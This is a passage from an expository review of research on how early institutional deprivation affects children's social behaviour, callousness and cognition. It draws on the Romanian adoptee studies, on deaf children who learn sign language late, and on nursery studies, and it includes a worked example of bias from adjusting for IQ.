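*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025), a similar study by the ERA researchers, tested whether stressful events by age 15 had a worse effect in young adulthood on adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions. It compared 70 of these adoptees with 100 others, who were either UK adoptees or had shorter stays. Trouble with peers, such as bullying, had a worse effect on depression and anxiety in the long-stay group (P = 0.03). Each extra event of this kind went with about 1.3 more symptoms in that group and practically none in the other. The study found no such difference for events outside the young people's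 control (P = 0.86) or events partly of their own making (P = 0.20).

The researchers also looked at autistic-like behaviour and over-friendliness with strangers combined, and found no sign that the effect of stressful events depended on early deprivation. One of the six tests gave a positive result, which could well be due to chance.

The Bucharest and ERA findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The Bucharest researchers found sensitisation for externalising problems but not for depression and anxiety, and the ERA analysis did not examine externalising problems. The ERA adoptees had also all moved to families, and the Bucharest children who moved to foster families did not show sensitisation either.

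The ERA result counts against a large role for stress in adolescence in the social problems most typical of institutional deprivation. Adoptees who had these problems at 15 tended to have them in their twenties, whatever happened to them in between. But stress in the first year or two of life could still have caused these problems, and neither study can test that.

### Learning that actions have results

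The best evidence for the missing-experience account comes from two simple computer games that the Bucharest children played at about age 13. Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

In one game, children tried to press a key at the right moment as a piñata swung across a screen. The piñata showed how many stars they could win (zero, one, two or four), and the stars counted towards a $10 prize. Most children were more accurate when more stars were at stake. Children in usual care improved less with larger rewards than fostered children did (P = 0.009), while the fostered children did about as well as those from ordinary families. Among children who had lived in institutions, those who had spent more of their lives there also improved less with larger rewards.

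In the other game, children pressed whichever of four buttons matched the number on the screen. The numbers were sometimes random and sometimes followed a repeating sequence of ten. Children usually become more accurate during the repeating sequence, often without realising why. The usual-care children improved less than the fostered children (P = 0.001), who improved less than children from ordinary families.

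Sheridan and colleagues suggest that the children in institutions had too few early chances to learn how one event leads to another. When a baby at home whimpers, somebody usually feeds it, picks it up or removes whatever is bothering it, so the baby learns that its actions have predictable results. In an institution that feeds babies on a timetable, whimpering makes little difference to what happens next.

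This explanation seems sensible, but the experiment can't rule out stress, because foster care changed both the children's stress and what they had a chance to learn. Poorer general thinking skills might also explain some of the difference, particularly in the button game.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether foster care helped the children by improving the skills measured in the games. Foster care seemed to reduce depression through better performance for rewards, and to improve friendships through better pattern learning. But it had no detectable overall effect on either depression or friendships. Teachers rated the two groups' relationships with other children at 3.23 and 3.22 out of 4. If foster care did improve friendships through pattern learning, it may also have made them worse in some other way, or the benefit may have been too small to detect with so few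 children. Alternatively, children who are good at spotting patterns may also tend to have more friends for some unrelated reason.

Even if the missing-experience account is right about these games, it offers limited support to the argument about values. The children seem to have lacked practice in noticing which actions bring rewards and which events follow which. That practice would help with learning almost anything, and it is very different from learning that other people matter.

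### Deprivation and threat

Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan, who worked on both the stress and the learning studies, have proposed a more general way to separate the two accounts. Their dimensional model distinguishes deprivation, the absence of input that a developing child needs, from threat, harm or the danger of harm. A baby left alone in a cot all day experiences mainly deprivation, while a child whose father hits him experiences mainly threat.

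In *The Value of Dimensional Models of Early Experience*, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2021) contrast this with the common practice of counting bad experiences. A child who has suffered physical abuse, violence at home and violence in the neighbourhood scores three, as does a child who has suffered emotional neglect, physical neglect and a mother's depression. The score doesn't show that the first child had too much of something harmful and the second too little of something necessary.

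The model predicts that deprivation mainly affects thinking and language, while threat mainly affects how children detect and respond to danger. Both can disturb the stress system. If the prediction is right, stress can't fully explain what happens to neglected children. If it did, violence would have the same effects as neglect, because it is at least as stressful.

*The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* (Wade, Wright and Finegold, 2022) reviews some evidence that suggests threat and deprivation affect children differently. Physically abused children recognise angry faces sooner than other children do, but they are no better at recognising other emotions. Neglected children do not have this advantage. Changes in the brain circuits that detect danger are also more consistent after threat than after deprivation. In long-term studies, both kinds of experience predicted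 later emotional and behavioural problems, but only deprivation seemed to do so through poorer language.

Other results separate the effects of threat and deprivation less clearly. One meta-analysis found poorer language after both, with no clear difference between them. The overall risk of psychiatric problems is also similar after threat and deprivation. *Dimensions of early life adversity and their associations with functional brain organisation* found some brain differences specific to one type of adversity and others shared by several types. In its sample, deprivation also divided into financial hardship and a lack of parental attention.

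Seth Pollak helped start this line of research around 2000 by comparing physically abused children with neglected ones, but later changed his mind. Smith and Pollak (2021), in *Rethinking Concepts and Categories for Understanding the Neurodevelopmental Effects of Childhood Adversity*, argue that the distinction between threat and deprivation is too vague to match anything in the brain. Researchers often classify hunger as deprivation, but to a small child it may feel like a threat to survival. A baby without a caregiver also has nobody to protect it. More than 95 per cent of maltreated children suffer more than one kind of maltreatment, so studies of children who suffered only one kind may tell us little about the others.

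Smith and Pollak also point to biological overlap between threat and deprivation. In both animals and people, either one can alter the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex, apparently in part through stress hormones. Both also seem to weaken the brain's response to rewards. If so, stress might explain the result of the piñata game.

McLaughlin and colleagues reply that researchers using the model should measure how much threat and how much deprivation each child experienced, rather than sort children into separate groups. They can then estimate the effect of each while controlling for the other. This works if the two aren't too closely correlated, and in large surveys the correlations between kinds of adversity are small to moderate. McLaughlin and colleagues had also said from the start that the stress system responds to both, but they argue that deprivation has other effects as well.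 Hearing no speech harms an infant's language even if the silence doesn't upset the infant, just as keeping one of a kitten's eyes closed makes the visual part of its brain develop abnormally even if the kitten doesn't mind.

In their rejoinder *Thinking Clearly About Biology and Childhood Adversity*, Pollak and Smith (2021) discuss the example of a child whose parent beats him. The child is in danger and also lacks comfort and protection from the person who should provide them. Pollak and Smith compare separating the danger from the lack of care to looking for the black and white threads in a grey sweater. They accept that closing an eye alters the brain, but point out that experimenters know exactly what the eye is missing. Measures such as the loss of a parent or a mother's level of education are much less precise. They also cite two studies that used the same reward game, but poor performance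 was attributed to deprivation in one and to threat in the other. A large study that followed people from birth for five decades found no consistent difference between the effects of threat and deprivation on the brain.

McLaughlin and colleagues are more convincing about language, because it is hard to see how a child could learn French from either stress or its absence. They are also right that two causes can overlap and still be separable. But Smith and Pollak's objection is stronger for the babies in Romania. When nobody came to a crying baby, the baby was distressed for longer and also missed being comforted. Because both happened every time, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

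*Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control* (2026) notes that early work on the model used low income as a sign of deprivation, whereas recent work treats it only as a risk factor for it. *Childhood trauma, peripheral inflammation, and neurocircuit alterations* (2026) accepts the distinction between threat and deprivation but warns that separating their effects depends on how researchers measure each one and deal with children who experienced both. Neither point helps much with the social effects, because the best evidence for the model concerns language, thinking and the detection of danger. There is no comparable evidence that deprivation, apart from the stress it causes, makes children care less about other people.

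### Numbness and callousness

Stress could also make a child look callous without reducing their concern for others. Psychologists distinguish two variants of callous-unemotional traits. *Callous-unemotional traits and anxiety in adolescents* describes teenagers with the primary variant as callous but not anxious, and those with the secondary variant as callous and very anxious.

The primary variant seems to begin with a fearless temperament, which may be genetic. A boy with this temperament feels little when his mother is angry with him for hurting his sister, so her anger teaches him little. He might therefore fail to develop a normal concern for others even in a good home.

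The secondary variant may develop after abuse or other trauma. For example, a boy whose father regularly beats his mother might at first be terribly upset by her crying but unable to stop it. A year later, he might go to his room, put on his headphones and feel nothing. On a questionnaire, he would probably score as unconcerned about other people's feelings. But his numbness is a defence against the distress her pain caused him, and his concern may return once he feels safe.

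Some evidence supports this picture. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* describes a study of adolescent boys in custody in which those with the secondary variant paid more attention to signs of distress than those with the primary variant. In another study, the right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces in callous young people who had suffered a lot of maltreatment than in those who had suffered little. Someone who had never learned to notice other people's distress should not respond like this. But these young people may notice distress without caring about it, since a boy in a violent home has good reason to watch people's faces for his own safety.

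The distinction between the variants is also not clear-cut. Gao and Raine (2024), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths*, describe the findings about their causes as mixed. In a study described in *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, the primary group was better than less callous teenagers at recognising anger, and the secondary group was better at recognising disgust. We might have expected the secondary group to be especially good at recognising anger, since abused children are quick to spot it. Researchers also disagree about when the variants appear. *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* cites evidence that they can be distinguished by age three, but also a recent study in which they could be distinguished only in school-age children.

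Neither variant is an obvious match for children from institutions. If their callousness were mainly numbness after trauma, the most callous ERA teenagers should have been unusually anxious, but Kumsta and colleagues found that they were not. The adoptees had by then spent more than eleven years with their new families, so any numbness had lasted long after the danger was over. Inborn temperament doesn't explain the Bucharest result either, because random assignment should have divided fearless babies about evenly between the groups, yet foster care reduced the number of very callous children.

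A third possibility is that early stress gave some children something like the fearless temperament of the primary variant. The Bucharest children in usual care had weaker bodily responses to stress and were also more likely to be very callous. McLaughlin and colleagues note that children with conduct disorder often have similarly weak responses. A child whose body hardly reacts to another person's anger or crying may be slow to learn from either. That would be general developmental damage, even though it affected his values, and good lessons in kindness might do little for him. Researchers could begin to test this by checking whether the children with the weakest stress responses were also the most callous, and whether this held among children of similar IQ.

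## Could cognitive delay explain the social effects?

Most of the children adopted from Romania were far behind for their age when they arrived, and some never fully caught up. A child who is slow to grasp what other people say, want or believe may get on badly with them even if he is kind. The odd social behaviour might therefore come from cognitive delay, and the children's values might be ordinary.

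### How a kind child can seem selfish

Cognitive delay could lead to social problems because low IQ often goes with weak theory of mind and executive function, and makes rules and explanations harder to follow. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Executive function is the skills people use to control their thinking and behaviour, such as resisting an impulse or keeping several things in mind. A boy who loves his grandmother may still tell her, when she gives him a book for his birthday, that he already has it. He needs theory of mind to realise that this will disappoint her, and executive function to hold back the remark. A girl who loses track of a board game may move when it isn't her turn, and the other children may call her a cheat. If they stop inviting her to play, she gets less practice with other children, so a modest delay at four could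 become a serious social problem by eight.

Tarullo and Gunnar (2005) suggest that problems with attention and executive function may make it harder for children from institutions to regulate their dealings with other people. They also conclude that early social experience helps to organise the brain circuits involved. If they are right, missing social input partly causes weak executive function, which is then a mediator of the social effects rather than a separate cause.

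Low IQ alone is not enough to explain the social effects. Many people with Down syndrome have much lower IQs than most of the Romanian adoptees, yet are affectionate and quick to comfort others. Some early evidence from ERA also suggests that the children's social difficulties were more specific than general slowness. *The pretend and social role play of children exposed to early severe deprivation* (Kreppner et al., 1999) found that the Romanian adoptees did less pretend play than the UK adoptees, and that differences in general ability and language did not account for this.

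### Theory of mind and self-control at age 11

In *Do Theory of Mind and Executive Function Deficits Underlie the Adverse Outcomes* (2008), Colvert, Rutter and other ERA researchers tested the cognitive explanation directly when the children were 11. They measured theory of mind with the Strange Stories task, in which a child hears about someone who says something that isn't literally true, such as a white lie or a joke, and has to explain why they said it. They measured one part of executive function with the Stroop task. In the usual version, a child sees a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink color without reading out the word.

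The Romanian adoptees did worse than the UK adoptees on both the theory of mind and executive function tasks, and those with more than six months of deprivation did worst. Low scores were also associated with quasi-autism, over-friendliness to strangers, and inattention and overactivity. But this does not show that poor theory of mind or executive function caused any of these problems, since deprivation could have caused the low scores and the problems separately. The researchers therefore used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between deprivation and each problem the test scores could explain.

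Theory of mind and executive function both seemed to mediate quasi-autism. Executive function possibly accounted for part of the inattention and overactivity. Probably neither ability mediated over-friendliness. Colvert and colleagues concluded that neither ability could account for the overall pattern of difficulties.

The result for quasi-autism is weaker evidence about its cause than it seems. The psychologist Francesca Happé devised the Strange Stories to study how autistic people understand others, so a low score may be another sign of a child's autistic-like difficulties rather than their cause. The children also took the test at age 11, years after most of those with quasi-autism had first shown signs of the condition.

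The result for over-friendliness is more useful. Scores on the theory of mind and self-control tasks apparently did not account for much of it, which is evidence against the idea that a child walks off with a stranger because he misjudges the stranger's intentions or cannot stop himself. However, the study used only one task for each ability, and a child's score on one task depends partly on luck and on whether he slept well. Such measurement error makes a real mediator look weaker than it is, so theory of mind or self-control may still play some part.

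The Bucharest trial offers another check, because foster care improved some of the children's social behaviour. If it did so by improving executive function, the fostered children should also have had better executive function than those in usual care. Bos, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of early psychosocial deprivation on the development of memory and executive function*, tested the children at about eight. Those who had lived in institutions did worse than other children on visual memory and executive function. Before the researchers adjusted for birth weight, head size and time in institutions, the foster and usual-care groups did not differ significantly on any measure. After the adjustment, they differed on one measure of executive function.

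Foster care therefore reduced the symptoms of both attachment disorders without clearly improving executive function, which counts against weak executive function as the main cause of those symptoms. However, the trial was small and could have missed a moderate improvement. The same argument does not apply to low IQ, because foster care did raise IQ.

Executive function explains the children's attention problems better. In *Reduced Working Memory Mediates the Link between Early Institutional Rearing and Symptoms of ADHD*, Tibu and colleagues tested 107 children from the Bucharest study and asked teachers about their inattention and impulsivity. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and poor working memory statistically mediated the link between early institutional care and both inattention and impulsivity. This makes sense, because a child who can't keep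 an instruction in mind is likely to look inattentive.

### IQ recovered more than social behaviour did

If low IQ kept the children's social problems going, those problems should have faded as IQ improved. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* by following the ERA adoptees from age six to between 22 and 25. The group with more than six months of deprivation had 98 members at age six, and 72 of them took part as adults. The researchers defined cognitive impairment as an IQ below 80.

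At age six, cognitive impairment was far more common in the long-stay group than among the UK adoptees (P = 0.0001). By adulthood there was no detectable difference in cognitive impairment (P = 0.76), but the long-stay group still had more autistic symptoms, over-friendliness, and inattention and overactivity. Fifteen people, about a fifth of the long-stay group, had no significant problem at any age.

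This is good evidence that low IQ in adulthood does not cause the social problems to persist. It is weaker evidence against the cognitive explanation in general, partly because IQ recovered less fully than it appears from the figures.

Golm, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of childhood deprivation on adult neuropsychological functioning*, tested 70 of the Romanian adoptees and 22 of the UK adoptees at about age 25. The average IQ was 95.0 for the Romanian adoptees and 107.6 for the UK adoptees. Golm and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier result by pointing out that someone whose IQ rises from 75 to 85 is no longer impaired by the earlier definition, but is still well below average. That is true, but it may not be the whole explanation, because if IQs in each group followed a bell curve, about 14 per cent of these Romanian adoptees would still be below 80, compared with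 about 1 per cent of the UK adoptees.

The change of test may also have exaggerated the recovery. Most of the fall in cognitive impairment came between 15 and adulthood, when the researchers switched from a four-part IQ test to one with two parts, vocabulary and copying patterns with blocks. Some adoptees may have done better on the shorter test because it left out tasks they found hard. Golm and colleagues used a version with four parts.

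A cognitive delay could also cause lasting social problems even if the child later catches up completely, and better IQ tests would not remove this difficulty. Suppose a girl understands as little at four as most children do at two. Her classmates are learning to take turns and make up after quarrels, and she can't follow what they are doing. By ten she may be as clever as they are, but she has had much less practice. To rule this out, researchers would need children who had missed the same social input but whose thinking had never fallen behind.

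Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported little that is relevant to values. The most relevant measure covered conduct problems, including dishonesty, fighting and defiance. Parents reported more of these in the long-stay group than among the UK adoptees (P = 0.005), but the young adults' own reports showed no such difference (P = 0.89). The researchers did not report on guilt or concern for others, although parents also rated callousness at the same follow-up.

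### Recognising feelings and remembering promises

Golm and colleagues tested the adults on two abilities that could easily affect how caring a person seems. In one test, participants saw a face for about half a second and chose whether it was happy, sad, angry or afraid. On the three unpleasant emotions, the Romanian adoptees were right 59 per cent of the time and the UK adoptees 67 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for IQ, the difference fell by more than half and was no longer significant. So when Romanian adoptees miss signs of distress, lower IQ may be part of the reason.

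The other ability was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. Participants worked on a word puzzle while trying to remember instructions, such as to sign their name when the examiner handed them a red pen. The Romanian adoptees did worse on this test even after adjustment for IQ. Some had already told interviewers that they had such trouble in daily life. A woman who forgets to call a friend after the friend's operation may seem not to care, even if she worried about her all morning.

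Among the Romanian adoptees, social problems were largely confined to those deprived for more than six months, but test scores had no significant correlation with length of deprivation. If these cognitive weaknesses caused the social problems, we might expect both to depend on length of deprivation in the same way. Golm and colleagues suggest that even a few months of deprivation may have harmed test performance. If so, some adoptees had the cognitive weaknesses without the social problems. But the correlations come from only 70 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of length of deprivation.

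Autistic symptoms correlated with low IQ and with several of the other weaknesses. However, people with more autistic symptoms also tended to have more ADHD symptoms, and once the researchers allowed for those, autistic symptoms were no longer significantly linked to the test results. So the tests seem to reflect attention more than social behaviour.

### Callousness went with inattention

*Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* (Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues, 2016) has the most relevant result for values. The researchers asked parents to fill in the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits again when the adoptees were in their early twenties. They compared long-stay adoptees who met the criteria for ADHD, long-stay adoptees who did not, and a group of UK adoptees and Romanian adoptees with little or no time in an institution.

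| Group | Average callousness score | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay, with ADHD | 35.8 | 93.3 |
| Long stay, without ADHD | 26.7 | 96.0 |
| Little or no deprivation | 26.0 | 102.7 |

The long-stay adoptees with ADHD scored about nine points higher for callousness than those without it, although their IQs differed by less than three points. Such a small difference in IQ is very unlikely to explain the gap in callousness, so the lower IQ of the high scorers at 15 seems less important than it did. Attention problems are a more likely explanation, either because inattentive people seem uncaring or because deprivation led to both inattention and callousness.

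Long-stay adoptees without ADHD scored about the same for callousness as people who had little or no deprivation. They scored 0.7 points higher, with a rough 95 per cent interval from two points lower to four points higher. If lacking a caregiver directly made people callous, these adoptees should have been more callous too, unless the effect was small or occurred only in those who also developed ADHD.

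However, the same parents rated both callousness and ADHD, so their rating of one may have influenced their rating of the other. Only 17 long-stay adoptees had ADHD, and Kennedy and colleagues did not have IQ scores for all of them.

Adults who had shown quasi-autism as children are another case in which lasting trouble with conversation need not mean indifference to other people. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that they were less likely than other long-stay adoptees to have had a romantic relationship (57 per cent compared with 86 per cent). But on a questionnaire about trust, communication and anger, they described their relationships with their adoptive parents as warmly as the other adoptees did.

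### Why adjusting for IQ does not settle the question

Researchers often say that a social difference remained, or disappeared, after they "controlled for IQ". Even with a huge sample and perfect tests, it can be badly wrong to treat what remains as the direct effect of deprivation on social behaviour and what disappears as the part due to low intelligence.

The following example is invented, and the numbers do not come from any study. Let D be 1 for a deprived child and 0 for any other child. IQ is the number of points by which a child differs from the average for children who were not deprived. U is an unmeasured health factor, such as mild brain damage from an infection that no doctor recorded. A higher U means worse health. U has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and is unrelated to deprivation. Suppose that:

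IQ = −12D − 6U + noise with a variance of 64

callousness = 3D − 0.2 × IQ + 2U

Deprivation adds 3 points of callousness directly. It also lowers IQ by 12 points, and each lost IQ point adds 0.2 points of callousness, for another 2.4 points. The total effect is 5.4 points. A researcher who simply compares deprived children with the others will estimate this total correctly, because the two groups are equally healthy on average.

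Now suppose she adjusts for IQ, hoping to find the direct effect of 3. She is then comparing deprived and non-deprived children with the same IQ, for example 12 points below average. Deprivation alone accounts for the 12 points in a deprived child, so there is no reason to expect unusually poor health. Something else must have lowered the IQ of a child who was not deprived, and poor health is one likely cause.

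The second child's health is likely to be worse by 0.72 units of U. Among children with the same history of deprivation, the variance of IQ is 100, of which health contributes 6² = 36 and noise contributes 64. The covariance between U and IQ is −6, so each missing IQ point predicts an extra 6/100 = 0.06 units of U, and 12 missing points predict 0.72 units. Since each unit of U adds 2 points of callousness, poor health gives the child who was not deprived an extra 1.44 points of callousness on average.

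| Source of callousness | Deprived child, IQ 12 below average | Other child, IQ 12 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of deprivation | 3 | 0 |
| Low IQ | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Poor health, on average | 0 | 1.44 |
| Total | 5.4 | 3.84 |

A regression on D and IQ will give a coefficient on D of 5.4 − 3.84 = 1.56. The researcher has underestimated the direct effect by almost half because she compared deprived children with less healthy ones. She will also conclude that low IQ accounts for 3.84 of the 5.4 points, or 71 per cent of the effect, when it accounts for 2.4 points, or 44 per cent.

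The regression can also overestimate the effect. If the hidden factor lowered IQ but made children less callous, so that the last term was −2U, the regression would return 4.44 instead of 3. Random assignment to foster care would not solve the problem. It would make the groups equally healthy on average, but comparing only children with the same IQ would undo that balance.

The same difficulty affects the ERA results. Golm and colleagues found that deprivation was associated with 2.78 more ADHD symptoms. After they adjusted for prospective memory and IQ, the difference fell to 0.92 (95 per cent interval −0.68 to 2.56) and was no longer significant. They concluded that these two abilities fully explained the link. The abilities may well explain a lot of it, but an unrecorded brain injury that affected IQ, memory and attention could have produced some of the reduction, and the interval is wide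 enough that nearly all of the original effect could remain. The researchers also measured the abilities in adulthood, so they could not show that poor memory came before inattention.

Likewise, in the quasi-autism study, childhood quasi-autism still predicted poor mental health and trouble with daily life after adjustment for IQ, ADHD and over-friendliness. This is some evidence that low IQ was not the only cause, but the estimate of the remaining effect could be too high or too low. The same problem can affect comparisons of long-stay adoptees with and without ADHD, because those who avoided ADHD despite a long stay may have been healthier to begin with.

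### Deaf children who meet sign language late

A better approach is to find children who missed one particular social input but were otherwise well looked after. Deaf children with hearing parents are the cleanest human case. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not know a sign language when the child is born. Unless a hearing aid or implant helps enough, the child may have very little conversation until he meets signers, often at school. His parents still feed him, play with him and pick him up when he cries.

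Deaf children of deaf parents make a good comparison with deaf children of hearing parents, because deaf parents sign to their children from birth. If deafness itself caused the social effects, both groups should show them.

In *Deafness, conversation and theory of mind* (1995), Peterson and Siegal gave a false-belief task to 26 signing deaf children in Australia, aged eight to 13 and of normal intelligence. About two-thirds failed, though hearing children usually pass such tasks at four or five. The researchers suggested that the deaf children had missed years of family conversation about what people think and feel, which is hard to conduct by pointing.

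Deaf children might do badly on tests of understanding other minds because they don't understand the questions, so Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, included tasks that needed very little language. They tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents who signed did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents were behind, even on the tasks with little language. So missing conversation seems to delay children's understanding of other minds, not just their ability to talk about it.

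A new sign language in Nicaragua let researchers study the same question in adults. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Then a school in Managua brought many deaf children together, and they began to develop a language. Younger children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer. The first signers therefore grew up with a simpler language, which had few signs for thinking and knowing.

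*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared signers from the first group, by then adults, with younger signers who had learned the richer language. To finish a story told in pictures, participants had to understand that one character was mistaken. The adults did worse than the younger signers, despite many more years among other people. Over the next two years, some adults learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

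The study was small, and nobody assigned people at random to learn more signs, so those who improved may have differed in other ways, such as spending more time with friends. Even so, hunger, an absent mother or general brain damage do not easily explain a difficulty that lessened in adulthood as people's language improved. This is much better evidence that a specific social input matters than anything from the Romanian orphanages.

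But the input mattered for understanding what other people believe, and none of these three studies tested concern for others. An adult who can't predict where a mistaken person will look for a toy may still share his lunch with that person. A year or two before they can pass a false-belief task, hearing toddlers often try to comfort someone who is crying, so children evidently don't need to understand false beliefs to care about others.

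Netten and colleagues (2015) came closer to testing concern in *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents*. They compared 122 young people who had hearing aids or cochlear implants with 162 who could hear normally. The deaf and hard-of-hearing group reported less understanding of other people's feelings and less desire to help. When the researchers staged upsetting events, this group paid more attention than the hearing group but did less to support the upset person.

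This might mean that they cared less, though we would not expect an indifferent child to watch someone closely. Some of them may not have known what had happened or what to say. The participants also differed widely in how much language they were exposed to early on, and they were not mainly late signers, so the study cannot show how a lack of early conversation affects a child's concern for others.

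## What happens when food and medical care are adequate but stable caregivers are missing?

Deaf children who are first exposed to sign language late miss years of conversation, but they usually have parents who feed and comfort them. Children in some institutions have decent food, doctors, toys and adults to talk to, but no stable caregiver. If these children grow up socially unusual in the way the Romanian adoptees did, hunger is unlikely to be the reason. If they grow up much like anyone else, lacking a stable caregiver is probably not enough on its own to cause those social difficulties.

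### Removing one thing at a time

In 2001 the American psychologist Megan Gunnar sorted institutions into three grades according to what they fail to provide. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues (2011), in *Children in Institutional Care*, describe the grades, which come to this:

| What is missing | Food and medical care | Stimulation | Stable caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | No | No |
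| Stimulation and relationships | Yes | No | No |
| Relationships only | Yes | Yes | No |

If institutions differed only in the ways the table shows, comparing them would be close to an experiment that removes one input at a time. Suppose children's average score for over-friendliness is 10 where everything is missing, 7 where food and medicine are adequate, 6 where stimulation is also adequate, and 2 in ordinary families. Hunger and illness would then account for three points, lack of stimulation for one, and lack of a stable caregiver for four.

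The subtraction works only if each kind of deprivation does the same harm whatever else is missing. A hungry, feverish baby may need comforting far more than a healthy one. If so, having no caregiver would do more harm in Romania than elsewhere, and some of the three points attributed to hunger would be due to the combination of hunger and having no caregiver. The grades also leave out hungry children with devoted mothers, so for them we have to return to studies like the one in Barbados.

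Real institutions also differ in several ways at once. *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* reports 10 to 30 children per caregiver in institutions that were deprived in every respect, and three to six in those with adequate food and medicine. A child in a Romanian orphanage therefore had less care as well as worse food than a child in a better-supplied institution. Adequate food doesn't guarantee good nutrition, because infections, parasites and stress, all common where children live in groups, can stop the gut absorbing nutrients (Gunnar and Reid, 2019, *Early Deprivation Revisited*).

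Van IJzendoorn and colleagues suggest a fourth grade, in which children have stable caregivers but no ordinary family life. In some SOS Children's Villages, for example, the same caregiver lives in a house with six to eight children. Comparing such a village with a similar institution whose staff kept changing would isolate the effect of a stable caregiver quite well.

### Good nurseries with changing nurses

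The London nurseries where Barbara Tizard worked come closest to lacking only stable caregivers. Therapeutic Care Journal's *Adoption*, a summary of Tizard's 1977 book, describes generous staffing, good surroundings and efforts to stimulate the children. But the nurseries discouraged personal relationships between staff and children, and student nurses often moved between groups. By age two, a child had typically had about 24 caregivers.

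Tizard followed 65 children who had entered the nurseries before they were four months old and stayed until they were at least two. At two, they were slightly behind in intellectual development and rather shy and clingy, but otherwise much like London children living at home. By four and a half, those who had gone to adoptive families had an average IQ of 115, and those who had gone back to their own parents averaged 100. Spending two years or more without a stable caregiver therefore did no obvious lasting damage to their general ability.

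Their social behavior was less ordinary. By four and a half they had lost their shyness and were friendly with every adult they met, including strangers. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005) describes the 26 children still in the nurseries at about that age. Eight had become attached to a particular caregiver, ten approached near-strangers as readily as people they knew, and eight were withdrawn and unresponsive.

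This is probably the best evidence that the lack of a stable caregiver can make children over-friendly without general developmental damage. Selection might explain the withdrawn children, since a child who ignores visitors is less likely to be adopted. It explains the over-friendliness less easily. Adopters may well like outgoing children, but in Tizard's sample only the nurses who adopted from their own nurseries had picked out a particular child. The children who went back to their own parents were also over-friendly.

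The adopted children and those who returned to their own parents had been through the same nurseries, so nursery care alone cannot explain later differences between them. At eight, the adopted children were still over-friendly, but no more difficult at home than children in a middle-class comparison group. The returned children were more anxious and aggressive than the others, and two-thirds had been to a doctor or psychiatrist. Many of their parents had complex problems, and the children may have inherited some of these, so their later homes may not be the whole cause. But if missing a caregiver for the first two years were enough to make a child aggressive, the adopted children should have been aggressive too.

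Tizard and Jill Hodges followed the children up at 16. The over-friendly teenagers tended to have no best friend and were not selective about friends. The adopted teenagers generally had good relationships with their adoptive parents. However, Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)* notes that only 42 of the original 65 families were still taking part, and those that dropped out may have been the ones having the most difficulty.

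A later British study, *Institutional care*, has a fairer comparison group, because all the children had lost their parents' care early. Nineteen had entered good-quality residential group care before their first birthday, and nineteen others, matched for sex, had gone to foster families at the same age. A fifth of the children in group care, or only about four, had no marked preference for particular caregivers, while every foster child had one. But chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in ten.

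### Athens and Hong Kong

The Metera Babies Center in Athens fed its children properly and gave them good medical care, but it was otherwise much worse than the London nurseries. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues describe newborns lying alone in small rooms, with one caregiver for up to seven of them. At about five months they moved into groups of 12. Each group had 12 caregivers, but they worked in shifts around the clock, so each looked after four to six children at a time. The center had toys and books, but the staff rarely had time to use them with the children. On a normal day an infant spent 17.5 hours in bed and 3.5 hours playing.

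More staff might not have helped much, since Metera's caregivers were less sensitive than mothers in a comparison group even when they had only one child to look after. McCall (2012) cites research at Metera to show that caregivers in institutions generally tend to be businesslike and talk little, even when they each have relatively few children.

So Metera seems to belong among the institutions that lacked both stimulation and relationships. But *Is Early Experience Destiny?* (Grant, Rushton and Simmonds, 2016) describes a Dutch study of 53 adults adopted from Metera, in which the researchers considered the care there relatively good. The adoptees were about as well adjusted as other Dutch adults, except that the men reported more depression. They had lived at Metera earlier than the children van IJzendoorn and colleagues describe, and had left at nine months on average, so both accounts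 may be accurate. But a single rating of the institution would be wrong for one group or the other.

Among younger adoptees, only 38 per cent of those from Metera had "good" outcomes at 13, according to Humphreys, Miron and colleagues in *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence among children*. In the ERA study, 92 per cent of children adopted by six months were doing well at 11, compared with 50 per cent of those adopted later. The researchers probably defined doing well differently. That is much more likely than a Greek centre with proper food and medicine having done more harm than the worst orphanages in Europe. The ERA team required a child to be doing well in at least six of seven areas, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed the percentage a great deal. Ages and adoptive families also differed. Comparisons between grades of institution have to rely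 on figures like these, collected by different people for different purposes.

The Hong Kong study has the most encouraging results. A team that included Grant, Rushton and Simmonds looked for 100 girls who had been adopted from Hong Kong orphanages into British families in the 1960s and 1970s. The team traced 99, and 72 agreed to take part, by then in their forties and fifties. They had lived in four orphanages of 65 to 450 children, which gave reasonable physical care but little personal attention. They had left at an average of 23 months, an age at which most of the ERA adoptees with a similar history of deprivation had at least one lasting problem.

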